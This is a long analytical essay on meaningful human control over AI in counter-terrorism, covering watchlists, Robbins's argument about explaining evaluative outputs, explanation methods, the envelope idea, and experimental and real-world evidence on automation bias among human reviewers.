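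Accuracy is harder to separate from control, since a machine that makes no mistakes might seem to need no control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no errors on new photographs. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A program for finding terrorists could likewise get a perfect score on test data that happened to include no researchers. Officials who relied on it would have avoided errors only by luck, until it wrongly flagged the student.

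A law could also create accountability without control, for example by making a minister pay compensation for every wrongful listing, including those the minister could not have prevented. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* (2024), discuss a related problem called "nominal human control", in which an organisation places people in a system mainly to satisfy a policy or to absorb the blame, but they have little or no power over what the system does. The student might get compensation under either arrangement, but nobody could have kept him off the list.

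### From a weapon to a suspect list

Most of these accounts come from the debate about weapons, but a suspect list differs from a weapon in ways that affect what control requires, most obviously in the time available. A missile shield must react faster than a person can, which is the main argument for letting it act first. The student's next flight may be weeks away, so an agency can hardly claim that it had no time to ask an analyst. It may blame its workload, since thousands of alerts can leave only moments for each, but the state can hire more analysts or issue fewer alerts.

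A watchlist entry also lasts much longer than an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry about the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar, because civilians may arrive after its launch. A watchlist entry can remain in force for years after the facts behind it have changed, so approving it once is not enough, and someone has to keep checking whether the reasons still hold.

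Officials can take the student off a list but cannot undo a killing, which is a reason to accept weaker control over light measures, such as a second look at a file, than over lethal ones. This reasoning is less convincing for a flight ban, because the student will still have missed his conference, and removing him from the list may not restore his freedom to travel if other governments have copied the entry.

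Reversal also depends on someone discovering the mistake, and secrecy makes that less likely. A mistaken strike often leaves witnesses, but the student may never learn why the airline turned him away, and if the measure is closer surveillance, he may not learn of it at all. He then cannot tell anyone about the thesis. Officials who hear of few mistakes will find it hard to predict how the program treats researchers. Secrecy also weakens tracing, because people who never face those they have wronged may not see themselves as answerable to them.

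Finally, more people share the decision. One employee labels the training examples, another builds the model, an analyst reviews the alert, a manager maintains the list and an airline clerk refuses the boarding pass. Each can assume that someone else has checked. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar problem with pilots, who depend on many engineers and inspectors they never meet. They argue that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. Before relying on the watchlist program, an analyst would need to ask whether it gives her any way to find an innocent explanation. If it does not, and she could not have known this, responsibility shifts back to its designers.

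### Whether the phrase is too vague

Because there are so many accounts of "meaningful human control", critics doubt that the phrase can guide anyone. Before offering their own theory, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that without one, lawmakers do not know which rules to write and engineers do not know what to build. The phrase also does not specify which people should have control. Wood adds that its vagueness can conceal a strict policy. If it requires human control over each individual attack, it amounts to a "ban in disguise" on autonomous weapons, including missile defences that hardly anyone objects to.

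Some defenders regard the vagueness as useful. Roff and Moyes write that "meaningful" serves mainly to show that the term still needs a collective definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a "constructive ambiguity" that may help states with different positions to negotiate. Vagueness may be useful in diplomacy, where the parties can settle the details later, but it does not help an analyst who is reviewing the student's file.

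Accounts of meaningful human control share a minimum. Kwik's five elements are evidence of this, since he drew them from proposals by many different parties. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* attributes a similar list to Roff and Moyes: predictable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, a chance to intervene in time and mechanisms for accountability. Boardman and McNeish report that a NATO research group described human control as the ability to make informed choices in time to influence a system's effects. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has changed its vocabulary but kept much of the content. Wood notes that the group now refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but in its 2025 draft the group still asks for effects that are predictable, traceable and explainable to those responsible.

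For a watchlist, the minimum would be roughly that someone knows enough about the program and the person it flags, has the time and power to change the result, and can be held accountable for it. By this standard, an analyst does not control the student's listing if they see only a score, have ten seconds per file, or cannot refuse. On Wood's account, the officials who set the limits could meet the same minimum at an earlier stage if they understood whom the program was likely to flag.

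The minimum does not specify how much knowledge or time is enough. Boardman and McNeish treat most of the ingredients of control as matters of degree, so an agency and its critics could accept the same list and still disagree about whether the student's analyst has meaningful control. The minimum also does not specify whether she should choose from several names or approve one at a time, or whether an agency should ask a program to judge who is a terrorist at all.

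## Which judgements should stay with people

A state should decide whether a machine may judge who is a terrorist before it asks which official should approve the result. Most accounts of meaningful human control take the machine's task as given and focus on how people can supervise it, which Robbins thinks is the wrong order. He writes that nobody puts CCTV cameras in children's bedrooms and then works out privacy rules for them, because the cameras don't belong there.

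### The dilemma about explanation

Whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the harm it can do, not on who or what makes it. Robbins demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but accepts "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. Putting someone on a no-fly list restricts their freedom, so it needs a justification whether an analyst or an algorithm made the choice.

A good track record does not justify an individual decision. If a sniper who has never hit a civilian shoots a child, her superiors cannot justify the shot by pointing to her record. This partly answers what Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls the "Better Decision Argument", that people have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. A record may be a good reason to choose one procedure over another, but a person kept off a flight is owed a reason that applies to them.

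Robbins uses "explanation" to mean the considerations that led to the output, stated so that a person can judge whether they justify it. A description of the model's calculations does not qualify. A correct output is not enough either, since a program might label a dangerous man dangerous because of his race. The explanation is mainly for the official who uses the program, who needs it to decide whether to accept or overrule the result. Any legal duty to give the affected person reasons is a separate matter.

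From this, Robbins derives a dilemma, which he calls a catch-22:

1. Some decisions, such as placing a person on a watchlist, need an explanation that justifies them.
2. If a machine-learning model makes such a decision, it must provide its reasons, and a person must be able to check that they are acceptable.
3. To check them, the person must already know which reasons are acceptable.
4. If people already know the acceptable reasons, programmers can write them into an ordinary program.
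5. Machine learning is therefore either impossible to check or unnecessary for these decisions.

Robbins tests the argument on a watchlist program that explains its choices. Suppose it lists a man because he is a Muslim, lives in a poor area and enjoys *The Godfather*. An analyst should reject this, since the film is irrelevant and the other two facts merely single out poor Muslims. Suppose instead it lists someone because he often writes about jihad in online forums, has downloaded issues of *Inspire* and frequently uses the encrypted app Telegram. Robbins thinks these facts together may justify the listing. But an analyst who can tell the good explanation from the bad one already knows what to look for, so the agency could have programmed those conditions directly.

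### Whether the dilemma holds

The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can often recognise a good reason without being able to list every good reason beforehand. The doctoral student who reads terrorist magazines for his thesis might well meet all three conditions that Robbins finds acceptable, and an ordinary program that applied them would then list him. An analyst who learned of the thesis would see at once that it changes the case, even if nobody had thought to write an exception for it.

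Robbins accepts that expertise can go beyond rules, and gives the example of dermatologists, who find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like. He doesn't ask them or a mole-detecting algorithm for an explanation, because a biopsy can show whether they were right. No comparable test exists for a suspected terrorist, so he wants reasons in that case. This is a good argument for demanding reasons, but it doesn't show that people who can judge reasons can also turn them into a program. If they can't, the better conclusion is that a person should make the decision, not that ordinary programmed rules should replace machine learning.

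Explanations can also expose mistakes. The analyst doesn't need a complete theory of terrorism to see that liking *The Godfather* is irrelevant, so even a partial explanation can give her grounds to reject an alert. It is less useful for approving one, because reasons with no obvious flaw may still not justify a flight ban. A reason that looks innocent can also hide a bad one, as when the system uses a person's neighbourhood as a proxy for their religion.

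An explanation might even reveal a reason nobody had considered. In Robbins's example, the program flags someone who looked up a material that no agency had thought dangerous. He would have investigators check whether the material can be used in bombs and, if so, add it to the ordinary rules or to analysts' guidance. Until they have done so, the flag is a lead about the material and does not justify listing the person.

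Another objection is that people can read some learned models. CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study for a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of decision trees, which are series of if-then choices extracted from training data. Officials could read such a tree before using it and remove any branch that relied on religion. Machine learning would then have found a rule that people had not listed but could still check. Robbins could reply that the approved tree is now an ordinary program, but he would have to concede that machine learning helped to draft it. In practice, a tree trained on data about a handful of confirmed terrorists would probably pick up coincidences, and few people could follow a tree with thousands of branches.

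Machine learning may also be needed to apply reasons that everyone accepts. A threat to kill civilians is an acceptable reason to investigate someone, but no programmer can write rules that detect every such threat in thousands of hours of recorded speech. A model could find likely passages for an analyst to listen to. This is a counterexample to the fourth premise, but it fits Robbins's wider position, because the analyst can check what the model found and decide what it means.

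### How far explanation methods have come

When nobody can read a model directly, developers use a second method to explain its output afterwards. One popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to a case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the output among the case's features by adding them in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

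Suppose a program gives a score of 10 to a person with neither suspicious downloads nor encrypted messages, 40 to someone with only the downloads, 20 to someone with only the messages, and 90 to someone with both. The downloads add 30 points if they are counted first and 70 if they are counted second, so their SHAP value is the average, 50. The messages add 10 or 50, so their value is 30. An analyst can tell from these two values that both features mattered, but not that the messages add little without the downloads. The values also don't show whether using encryption should count against anyone.

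In a later article, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) doubts that anyone can tell whether such explanations are accurate. He compares them to a translation from a language the reader doesn't know. The model has found patterns that people cannot put into words, so they cannot check the explanation against those patterns. He also cites an experiment in which people with advanced mathematical knowledge classified cases. Those given SHAP explanations did no better than those without them, and found the explanations confusing. Robbins concludes that these methods can help researchers form hypotheses, for instance about the signs of skin cancer, but cannot solve an ethical problem with an opaque system.

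This is slightly overstated, because testers can check some explanations indirectly. If SHAP attributes much of a score to the encrypted messages, testers can delete the messages and see whether the score falls. They can also train a model on a rule they have chosen and check whether the explanation identifies it. These tests can expose a false explanation, but passing them does not prove that an explanation is complete.

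CERRE described explanation techniques and new kinds of model as playing "catch-up", and warned that some explanations make users complacent. Language models have since made explanations much easier to read by putting them in ordinary sentences. Robbins's worry about translation still applies, because a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its output. In 2026, an official can therefore often get a plausible account of why a model flagged someone, but has no guarantee that it is accurate.

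### The envelope

People can know a great deal about a program even if they cannot follow how it reaches its outputs. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the idea to explain that dishwashers work well because engineers built a closed box around a simple machine instead of building a humanoid robot to wash dishes at the sink. Robbins applies the idea to the ethics of AI. His envelope consists of known limits on a system's training data, inputs, outputs, function and place of use (which he calls its "boundaries"). The table applies these five elements to two of his examples.

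| Element | Program that finds weapons in bags | Program that scores people for radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | X-ray images of bags, including many with weapons | Past cases that someone labelled as radicalised |
| Inputs | An X-ray image of one bag | Almost anything a person might post online |
| Outputs | "Weapon" or "no weapon" | A level of risk |
| Function | To find weapons | To find people likely to become radicalised |
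| Boundaries | An airport checkpoint | Social media, on any subject |

Each element helps officials decide when to use a system. If a program for analysing phone activity was trained only on data about al-Qaeda and Islamic State, an agency should hesitate to use it on the far right. A program that looks for money laundering in one bank's transactions is easier to control than one that also analyses customers' faces and emails. Tight limits on one element can make up for ignorance about another. Robbins would accept a robot that blows up roadside bombs even if nobody knew how it chose its targets, as long as it operated where it could not hurt anyone.

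Users can also lack control over a system because they do not know what it does. Robbins imagines a digital assistant that helps analysts search for terrorists. If an ordinary search could trigger an evaluation that automatically put someone on a no-fly list, an analyst who did not know this might bar a person from flying without intending to.

The bag scanner and the radicalisation score differ most in what people can verify. A guard who doubts the scanner can open the bag. Robbins would similarly allow a program to search images for armed people, because an analyst can check the same images for weapons. The program would only identify people as armed, and the analyst would still have to work out whether they were terrorists, soldiers or hunters.

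Testers can also test the scanner by hiding weapons in bags and counting how many it misses. They can't test a radicalisation score this way, because they can't add known future terrorists to a social network's users. Robbins accepts that such a score might produce fewer false positives than human analysts do, but he thinks this would be almost impossible to establish, especially before the program was in use.

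An envelope does not settle whether a task is acceptable. Robbins points out that people know exactly how guns work and have meaningful control over them, yet easy access to guns still leads to many deaths. An envelope also does not ensure that a program works well, although testers can at least use a clearly defined function to decide what counts as success.

### Four conditions for control

Robbins concludes that a state must meet four conditions to keep meaningful human control over AI in counter-terrorism:

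- It trains the algorithm on data collected in keeping with liberal democratic values.
- The people whom the algorithm is meant to protect help to legitimise its tasks, which requires the state to be actively transparent.
- It does not delegate outputs that need explanations.
- It creates an envelope for the algorithm.

Under the first condition, a state may collect bulk data about a group only if there is evidence that the group is engaged in terrorism against it, and must delete the data when that justification lapses. It may not make technology companies keep data they would otherwise delete. Developers must also label the data fairly, or the program will reproduce old prejudices about who looks like a terrorist.

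This may not be a condition of control. A government could understand and command every detail of a program it had trained on stolen data. Robbins compares such a program to medical knowledge gained from forced experiments on vulnerable people. The comparison suggests that using the program would be wrong, but doctors could fully control a treatment developed that way. The first two conditions make more sense if control includes citizens' control over the state, as Robbins intends. The last two concern officials' control over the machine, and a secretive government could meet them while violating the first two.

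Robbins also suggests that an algorithm must work reasonably well before anyone can have meaningful control over it, but he leaves this out of his final list. The third condition is the most restrictive, and he admits it is incomplete because it does not identify which outputs need explanations.

### Evaluations with grave consequences

Robbins ends the dissertation by hypothesising that the outputs that need explanations are evaluative ones with morally significant consequences, such as the surveillance, detention or killing of people who might not be terrorists. An evaluative output is a judgement of how good, bad, dangerous or deserving something is, rather than a description of a feature that people can check. He later broadened the hypothesis in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), where he argues, for four reasons, that people should not delegate evaluative outputs to machines at all.

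The first is that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates. Robbins gave Delta the example of an airport camera. One system reports that a person has stayed within the same two metres for more than two minutes, and staff can check the footage to verify this. Another reports that the person is "suspicious", and nothing in the footage would settle whether that is true. An agency could compare the system's output with the judgements of experienced officers, but agreement would show only that the output matches their opinions, including their prejudices. The agency could also wait to see who turned out to be a terrorist, but a person may have given officers good reason for suspicion and still be innocent.

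Secondly, *What machines shouldn’t do* argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires. This argument is less persuasive on its own, because an official could treat a machine's evaluation as one piece of evidence and take responsibility for the final judgement.

The third reason is that machines should not be in a position to change people's values. If a program labels thousands of travellers suspicious, new officers may learn what "suspicious" means from its labels. *States' Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), a commentary from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, describes a similar danger. There is no internationally agreed definition of a terrorist threat, so a learned model in effect determines what counts as one, and the meaning may broaden without anyone noticing.

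Finally, people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI cannot reliably supply those considerations. This reason restates the dilemma about explanation, and it is only as strong as Robbins's doubts about explanation methods. If those methods became trustworthy, the first and third reasons would still hold.

States already use evaluative scores. ICCT cites SKYNET, which rated phone users in Pakistan, and RADAR-iTE, which German police introduced in 2017 to assess the risk posed by suspected Islamist extremists. A high rating can lead to wiretaps, electronic monitoring or preventive detention. ICCT treats RADAR-iTE as an AI system, but its full German name calls it a "rule-based" analysis. Officials can therefore see how it reached a rating, which would satisfy part of Robbins's demand. The rating is still a judgement of how dangerous someone is, and readable rules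 can fail to account for an innocent explanation, just as a learned model can.

### Machines that reason morally

If machines should not evaluate because they lack moral agency, one response is to build moral reasoning into them, a project known as machine ethics. Robbins and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe reject this project in a co-written chapter. They grant for the sake of argument that it could succeed, but ask whether anyone has given a good reason to attempt it.

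Some supporters consider moral machines inevitable, because machines will increasingly work in situations where lives are at stake. Robbins and van Wynsberghe reply that a machine can work in such a situation without making the moral decision. An algorithm might search satellite images for terrorist training camps and alert an operator, who could see that the supposed camp was a wedding and ignore the alert. (By Robbins's later standard, the algorithm should report something more neutral, such as a gathering of armed men, because an image cannot show that a camp is a terrorist one.)

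Others argue that complex machines will need morality to avoid doing harm when they encounter situations their designers did not foresee. Robbins and van Wynsberghe answer that people can limit where a machine operates and what it can do. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but the move will be harmless. Guards on lawnmowers and door sensors on lifts keep people safe without the machines needing morality.

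The most serious argument for moral machines is that they might reason better than people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes to build military robots that obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. Robbins and van Wynsberghe object that calling a machine morally better requires a standard of moral truth, which philosophers dispute. This objection is too broad, since people can agree that shooting prisoners is wrong without agreeing on a theory of ethics. But a robot could follow a ban on shooting prisoners as a simple constraint, without moral reasoning. The objection is stronger for contested decisions, such as whether the evidence against the doctoral student is enough to ground him. Robbins and van Wynsberghe add that people who hand such decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them well.

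### Whether "suspicious" is a fact or a value

Robbins treats "suspicious" as a value judgement, but the word usually combines an estimate of how likely someone is to be planning an attack with a verdict that this likelihood is high enough to justify doing something. How likely the person is to be planning an attack is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it precisely.

An alert in the earlier border example raised the chance that Mara was a real suspect to about 1 in 112. Data cannot show whether that justifies a second look at her file, a search of her luggage or months of surveillance. That depends on how much intrusion on innocent people is acceptable to prevent an attack. A developer who sets the score at which the program displays "suspicious" makes this judgement for every traveller, perhaps without realising it.

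An agency could separate the two parts by having the program give only a probability and having officials set and defend a threshold for each measure. This would give machines a larger role than Robbins allows. But the probability would be hard to test because there are few confirmed terrorists, and even the estimate would contain some value judgements because people disagree about who counts as a terrorist.

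Defining "loitering" also involves a value judgement. Someone had to decide that standing still for two minutes was worth reporting, and the rule will flag homeless people and lost tourists. The advantage of such a rule is that officials know what it is and can be asked to justify or change it.

Ranking people for review is harder to classify. Suppose a program ranks 10,000 flagged travellers and the agency has time to examine only the first 500. The ranking then excludes the other 9,500 from review, and no official will find out whether it was right to exclude them. Robbins discusses a similar problem with software that picks the best candidate for a job. Even if the person does well, someone nobody interviewed may have been better. Officials who have a program rank people by "most suspicious" are therefore delegating an evaluation. If the program ranks people by the number of calls to a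 known bomb-maker, officials delegate only the counting, because they chose the criterion and can check the total.

Under the dissertation's hypothesis, this delegation is acceptable if a high rank leads only to a brief check of existing records, but not if it leads to surveillance or a flight ban. Robbins told Delta that society could require a human analyst to explain why there is reasonable suspicion about a person before an agency starts collecting all their information. An analyst who can do this without mentioning the program's ranking has made the judgement herself.

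## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

When an analyst gives her own reasons for suspecting someone, she has made the judgement herself only if she would have cleared the person had she found none. Research on how often people correct a computer's mistakes is mostly discouraging, but the results are mixed, and few experiments tested people who review suspects for a living.

### What a reviewer adds

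In the earlier border example, the program flagged 90 real suspects and 10,000 innocent travellers. Suppose a reviewer upholds the flag for 80% of the real suspects and 5% of the innocent travellers. That leaves 72 suspects and 500 innocent travellers, so about 13% of the people still flagged are real suspects, compared with 0.9% before the review. She clears 9,500 innocent travellers but also 18 suspects, in addition to the 10 the program missed. The table compares her with three other reviewers.

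| Reviewer | Suspects passed on | Innocent people passed on | Share who are suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (keeps 80% of true alerts, 5% of false) | 72 | 500 | 13% |
| Hurried (80%, 20%) | 72 | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Approves nearly everything (99%, 98%) | 89 | 9,800 | 0.9% |
| Dismisses nearly everything (10%, 0.1%) | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A reviewer who approves nearly everything barely changes the precision. Even though a human signs every file, the 9,800 innocent people are hardly better off than they would be without a review.

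The careful reviewer rejects 94% of the program's alerts, so an agency should worry if its reviewers rarely reject any. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing good work, because someone who rejected 94% of the alerts at random would keep only about five of the 90 suspects. European officials discarded more than 80% of passenger alerts in 2018 and 2019, but nobody knows how many of those alerts were for real suspects.

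### Why reviewers go along with an alert

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer has Mara questioned only because the program matched her. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the computer did not point it out. For example, one of the 10 suspects the program missed might behave oddly at the airport, and an officer who notices might let it go because there was no alert.

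Two other biases affect how the officer reads Mara's file. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The officer may search for Mara's contacts in the region without checking whether she has a sick relative there. Assimilation bias is the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one expects. If Mara sent money to a clinic abroad to pay her father's hospital bill, the officer may think she was helping wounded fighters. More data will not necessarily help, because the officer may interpret it in the same way.

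Expectations can also make people reject a computer that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, preferred their own mistaken judgement.

Officials have more reason to fear clearing an attacker than referring an innocent traveller. If someone carries out an attack after being cleared, investigators will find the officer's name on the file. If she refers an innocent traveller, perhaps nobody will find out. There are about 111 innocent people for every suspect. If an officer cannot tell them apart, and expects more than 111 times as much blame for clearing an attacker as for referring an innocent person, she protects herself best by referring everyone. She could do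 this without being biased, so training her to resist bias would not stop her.

Time pressure has a similar effect. Reviewing the alerts takes about 3,360 hours at 20 minutes each, but 168 at one minute. In one minute an officer can read why the program flagged Mara, but has little time to look for an innocent explanation. Officers may also get worse at finding such explanations over the years. Green (2022) notes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to decline.

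However, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people often stop using an automated aid because of its false alarms, and a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when the computer was consistently very accurate. A program whose alerts are wrong 99% of the time should therefore make its users suspicious, but only if they find out that the alerts were wrong. An officer who passes Mara's case on and never hears what happened can keep believing that the program is usually right. If she hears that hundreds of cases came to nothing, she may start dismissing all the alerts, including the 90 that matter.

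### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

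Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. This rate was also about 3.5 percentage points higher in the harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

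However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly in practice, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%. The cadets were already better at the task during practice, with 77% correct against 52%, but the gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this. They think military training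 may explain the gap, although their experiment could not show this. The experiment also did not test for errors of omission.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much more common problem than over-reliance. This figure is doubtful. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 1,592 trials they list for the public are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which is about 1,560 (702 people played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about four-ninths of them). Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases where people kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

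Reviewers may also be selective about which advice they accept. In experiments on judging teachers, participants did not favour an algorithm's prediction over a human expert's when other evidence contradicted it. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or a person, if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. If border officers behave the same way, they will correct the program's mistakes about some travellers but not others, and the people they refer onward will be a more biased selection than those the program flagged.

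### Advice from language models

Older decision aids typically gave a score or a recommendation. A language model also gives a fluent explanation, which makes its advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied how people handle such advice. Participants solved puzzles that test whether people stop to question their first intuition. Some could consult a chatbot programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one.

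Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants who consulted a chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking* reports that across the three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

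On these figures, the chatbot would have to be right more than 37.5% of the time for people to gain from consulting it. In the border example, fewer than 1% of alerts concern a real suspect. A reviewer who treats an alert only as a prompt to look further differs from someone who copies a chatbot's answer. But if an agency had a language model write up each alert as a case against the traveller, the reviewer would be reading fluent arguments, nearly all of them wrong.

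Puzzles are a poor stand-in for a border officer's work, since little depends on them and the participants had no training for the task. When Shaw and Nave rewarded accuracy and told participants straight away whether each answer was right, the participants overrode the chatbot's mistakes much more often, but border officers seldom get such feedback.

### How officials behave at work

Evidence from real agencies is less tidy, but it concerns people doing their own jobs. Green cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges have erred differently, and in several places they often detained defendants before trial against an algorithm's advice to release them. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

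The police trusted the computer too much and the judges frequently ignored it, but both groups leaned towards suspicion. Fear of being blamed for letting a dangerous person go could explain this. Giving reviewers the power to overrule a program therefore does not guarantee that they will use it in favour of the innocent.

Some officials do catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green mentions an evaluation which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Thea Snow's interview study of front-line officials, summarised in The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing*, found that most combined the algorithm's advice with their own judgement, some ignored it, and few simply deferred to it. However, interviews may understate deference, because people often do not notice that an algorithm has influenced them.

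### Green's case against relying on review

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. He objects that agencies can easily satisfy a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer, and that relying on officials' discretion assumes people know when to disagree with an algorithm, which most of the evidence contradicts.

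Documents that call for "meaningful" human involvement suggest that reviewers must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that meeting these requirements does not solve the problem. Reviewers who can overrule an algorithm often do so wrongly. Explanations can make reviewers trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong, and people keep deferring to computers even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

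His second argument is that these policies let a government use an algorithm even when it doubts that the algorithm is accurate or fair. Normally, it would have to improve the algorithm or give it up. Instead, it can promise that an official will check every result, which gives the public a "false sense of security". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

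Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm in important decisions, it should have to show in writing that the task suits an algorithm and that the proposed oversight works. Developers would run laboratory tests of how people use the algorithm, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners. The agency could adopt it only if these tests suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it, and if the public or an elected body approved. The agency would then keep monitoring how its staff used the algorithm.

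Green would bar untrustworthy algorithms from any part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. This would seem to rule out scoring people as likely terrorists, since the score depends on contested judgements and there are too few confirmed cases to show that it is reliable. Green therefore largely agrees with Robbins, although he would let a trustworthy algorithm assist with high-discretion decisions if rigorous research showed a benefit.

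Part of Green's argument fits counter-terrorism badly. He calls oversight an almost impossible task because governments adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, then ask those people to check the predictions. But a border officer who can telephone Mara's employer or question Mara herself can check the prediction against information the program didn't have. Green's objection does apply to an officer who has only the booking.

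Poor review can still be useful. The careful reviewer in the example is wrong about 87% of the people she passes on, but removing her would expose another 9,500 innocent travellers to whatever comes next. Green argues that the presence of reviewers should not be what makes a doubtful program acceptable, but he does not propose simply removing them and leaving the algorithm to decide.

### Lavender and the limits of the military comparison

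The best-known dispute about human review concerns Lavender, one of the systems the Israeli military used to generate target recommendations in Gaza. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. They cite later reporting in the *Washington Post* and write that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

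These accounts suggest different failures. If operators had only seconds, they could not have checked much, and more time might have helped. But if commanders had decided how much uncertainty to accept, even a careful operator could have approved a mistaken target without breaking any rule. In that case, the commanders' choice of threshold would have been the control that mattered. Border agencies face the same choice when they decide how strong a match must be before an officer sees it.

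The comparison with Mara's case is otherwise limited. In a war zone, the share of people who are fighters may be far higher than the share of air passengers who are terrorists, so the same error rates would produce a different mix of true and false alerts. Military operators may also have less time to check, and nobody can undo a killing. Evidence that soldiers approved targets too readily would therefore be a reason to test whether border officers also approve alerts too readily, but it would not show that they do.

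Military accidents show that an organisation's habits can matter as much as an individual's bias. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed, contributing to three deaths. The operators' established practice was to default to the automated settings. An agency could create the same habit by treating "pass it on" as the normal response to an alert.

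### What might make review better

Agencies could ask reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the program's assessment. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but some remains. Participants in the aircraft experiments also answered first, and members of the public still followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18% of the time. In counter-terrorism, officers receive a file because the program flagged it, so the file's arrival already reveals the program's assessment. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in unflagged files. Adding one for every alert would double the 3,360 hours of work.

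Having two people review each alert can help a great deal if they make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers are each as good as the careful one in the example and their errors are independent. If both must agree before a case goes further, they pass on about 58 suspects and 25 innocent people, so 70% of those passed on are suspects, but they miss 32 of the 90 suspects. If either one can pass a case on alone, they pass on 86 suspects and 975 innocent people, so only 8% are suspects.

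Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. If neither knows about Mara's father, both may misread her trip, and a second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may defer to it. The second should decide without seeing that verdict and, where possible, have another source of information. Using a language model as the second reviewer would not guarantee independence. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that check software rely too much on another tool's assurances.

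A minimum review time per file would stop an officer from clearing a queue in seconds. It would be easy to enforce, but an officer can keep a file open for 20 minutes without thinking about it. The aircraft experiments offer only weak support for such a rule, because the harder rounds had both shorter time limits and more hidden features, and either might explain the higher rate of changed answers. A time minimum would probably be most useful as a limit on workload, because it would force the agency to hire more reviewers or issue fewer alerts.

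Some agencies require officials to give written reasons when they overrule an algorithm, and sometimes to get a supervisor's approval too. Green thinks this deserves testing. It could easily backfire, because it makes agreeing with the algorithm easier than overruling it. An officer at the end of a shift who can pass a flagged traveller on with one click, but needs a paragraph and a signature to clear her, will probably pass her on. Agencies should ask for reasons when an officer passes a case on, since that is the decision that harms the traveller, and should not accept the alert itself as a reason.

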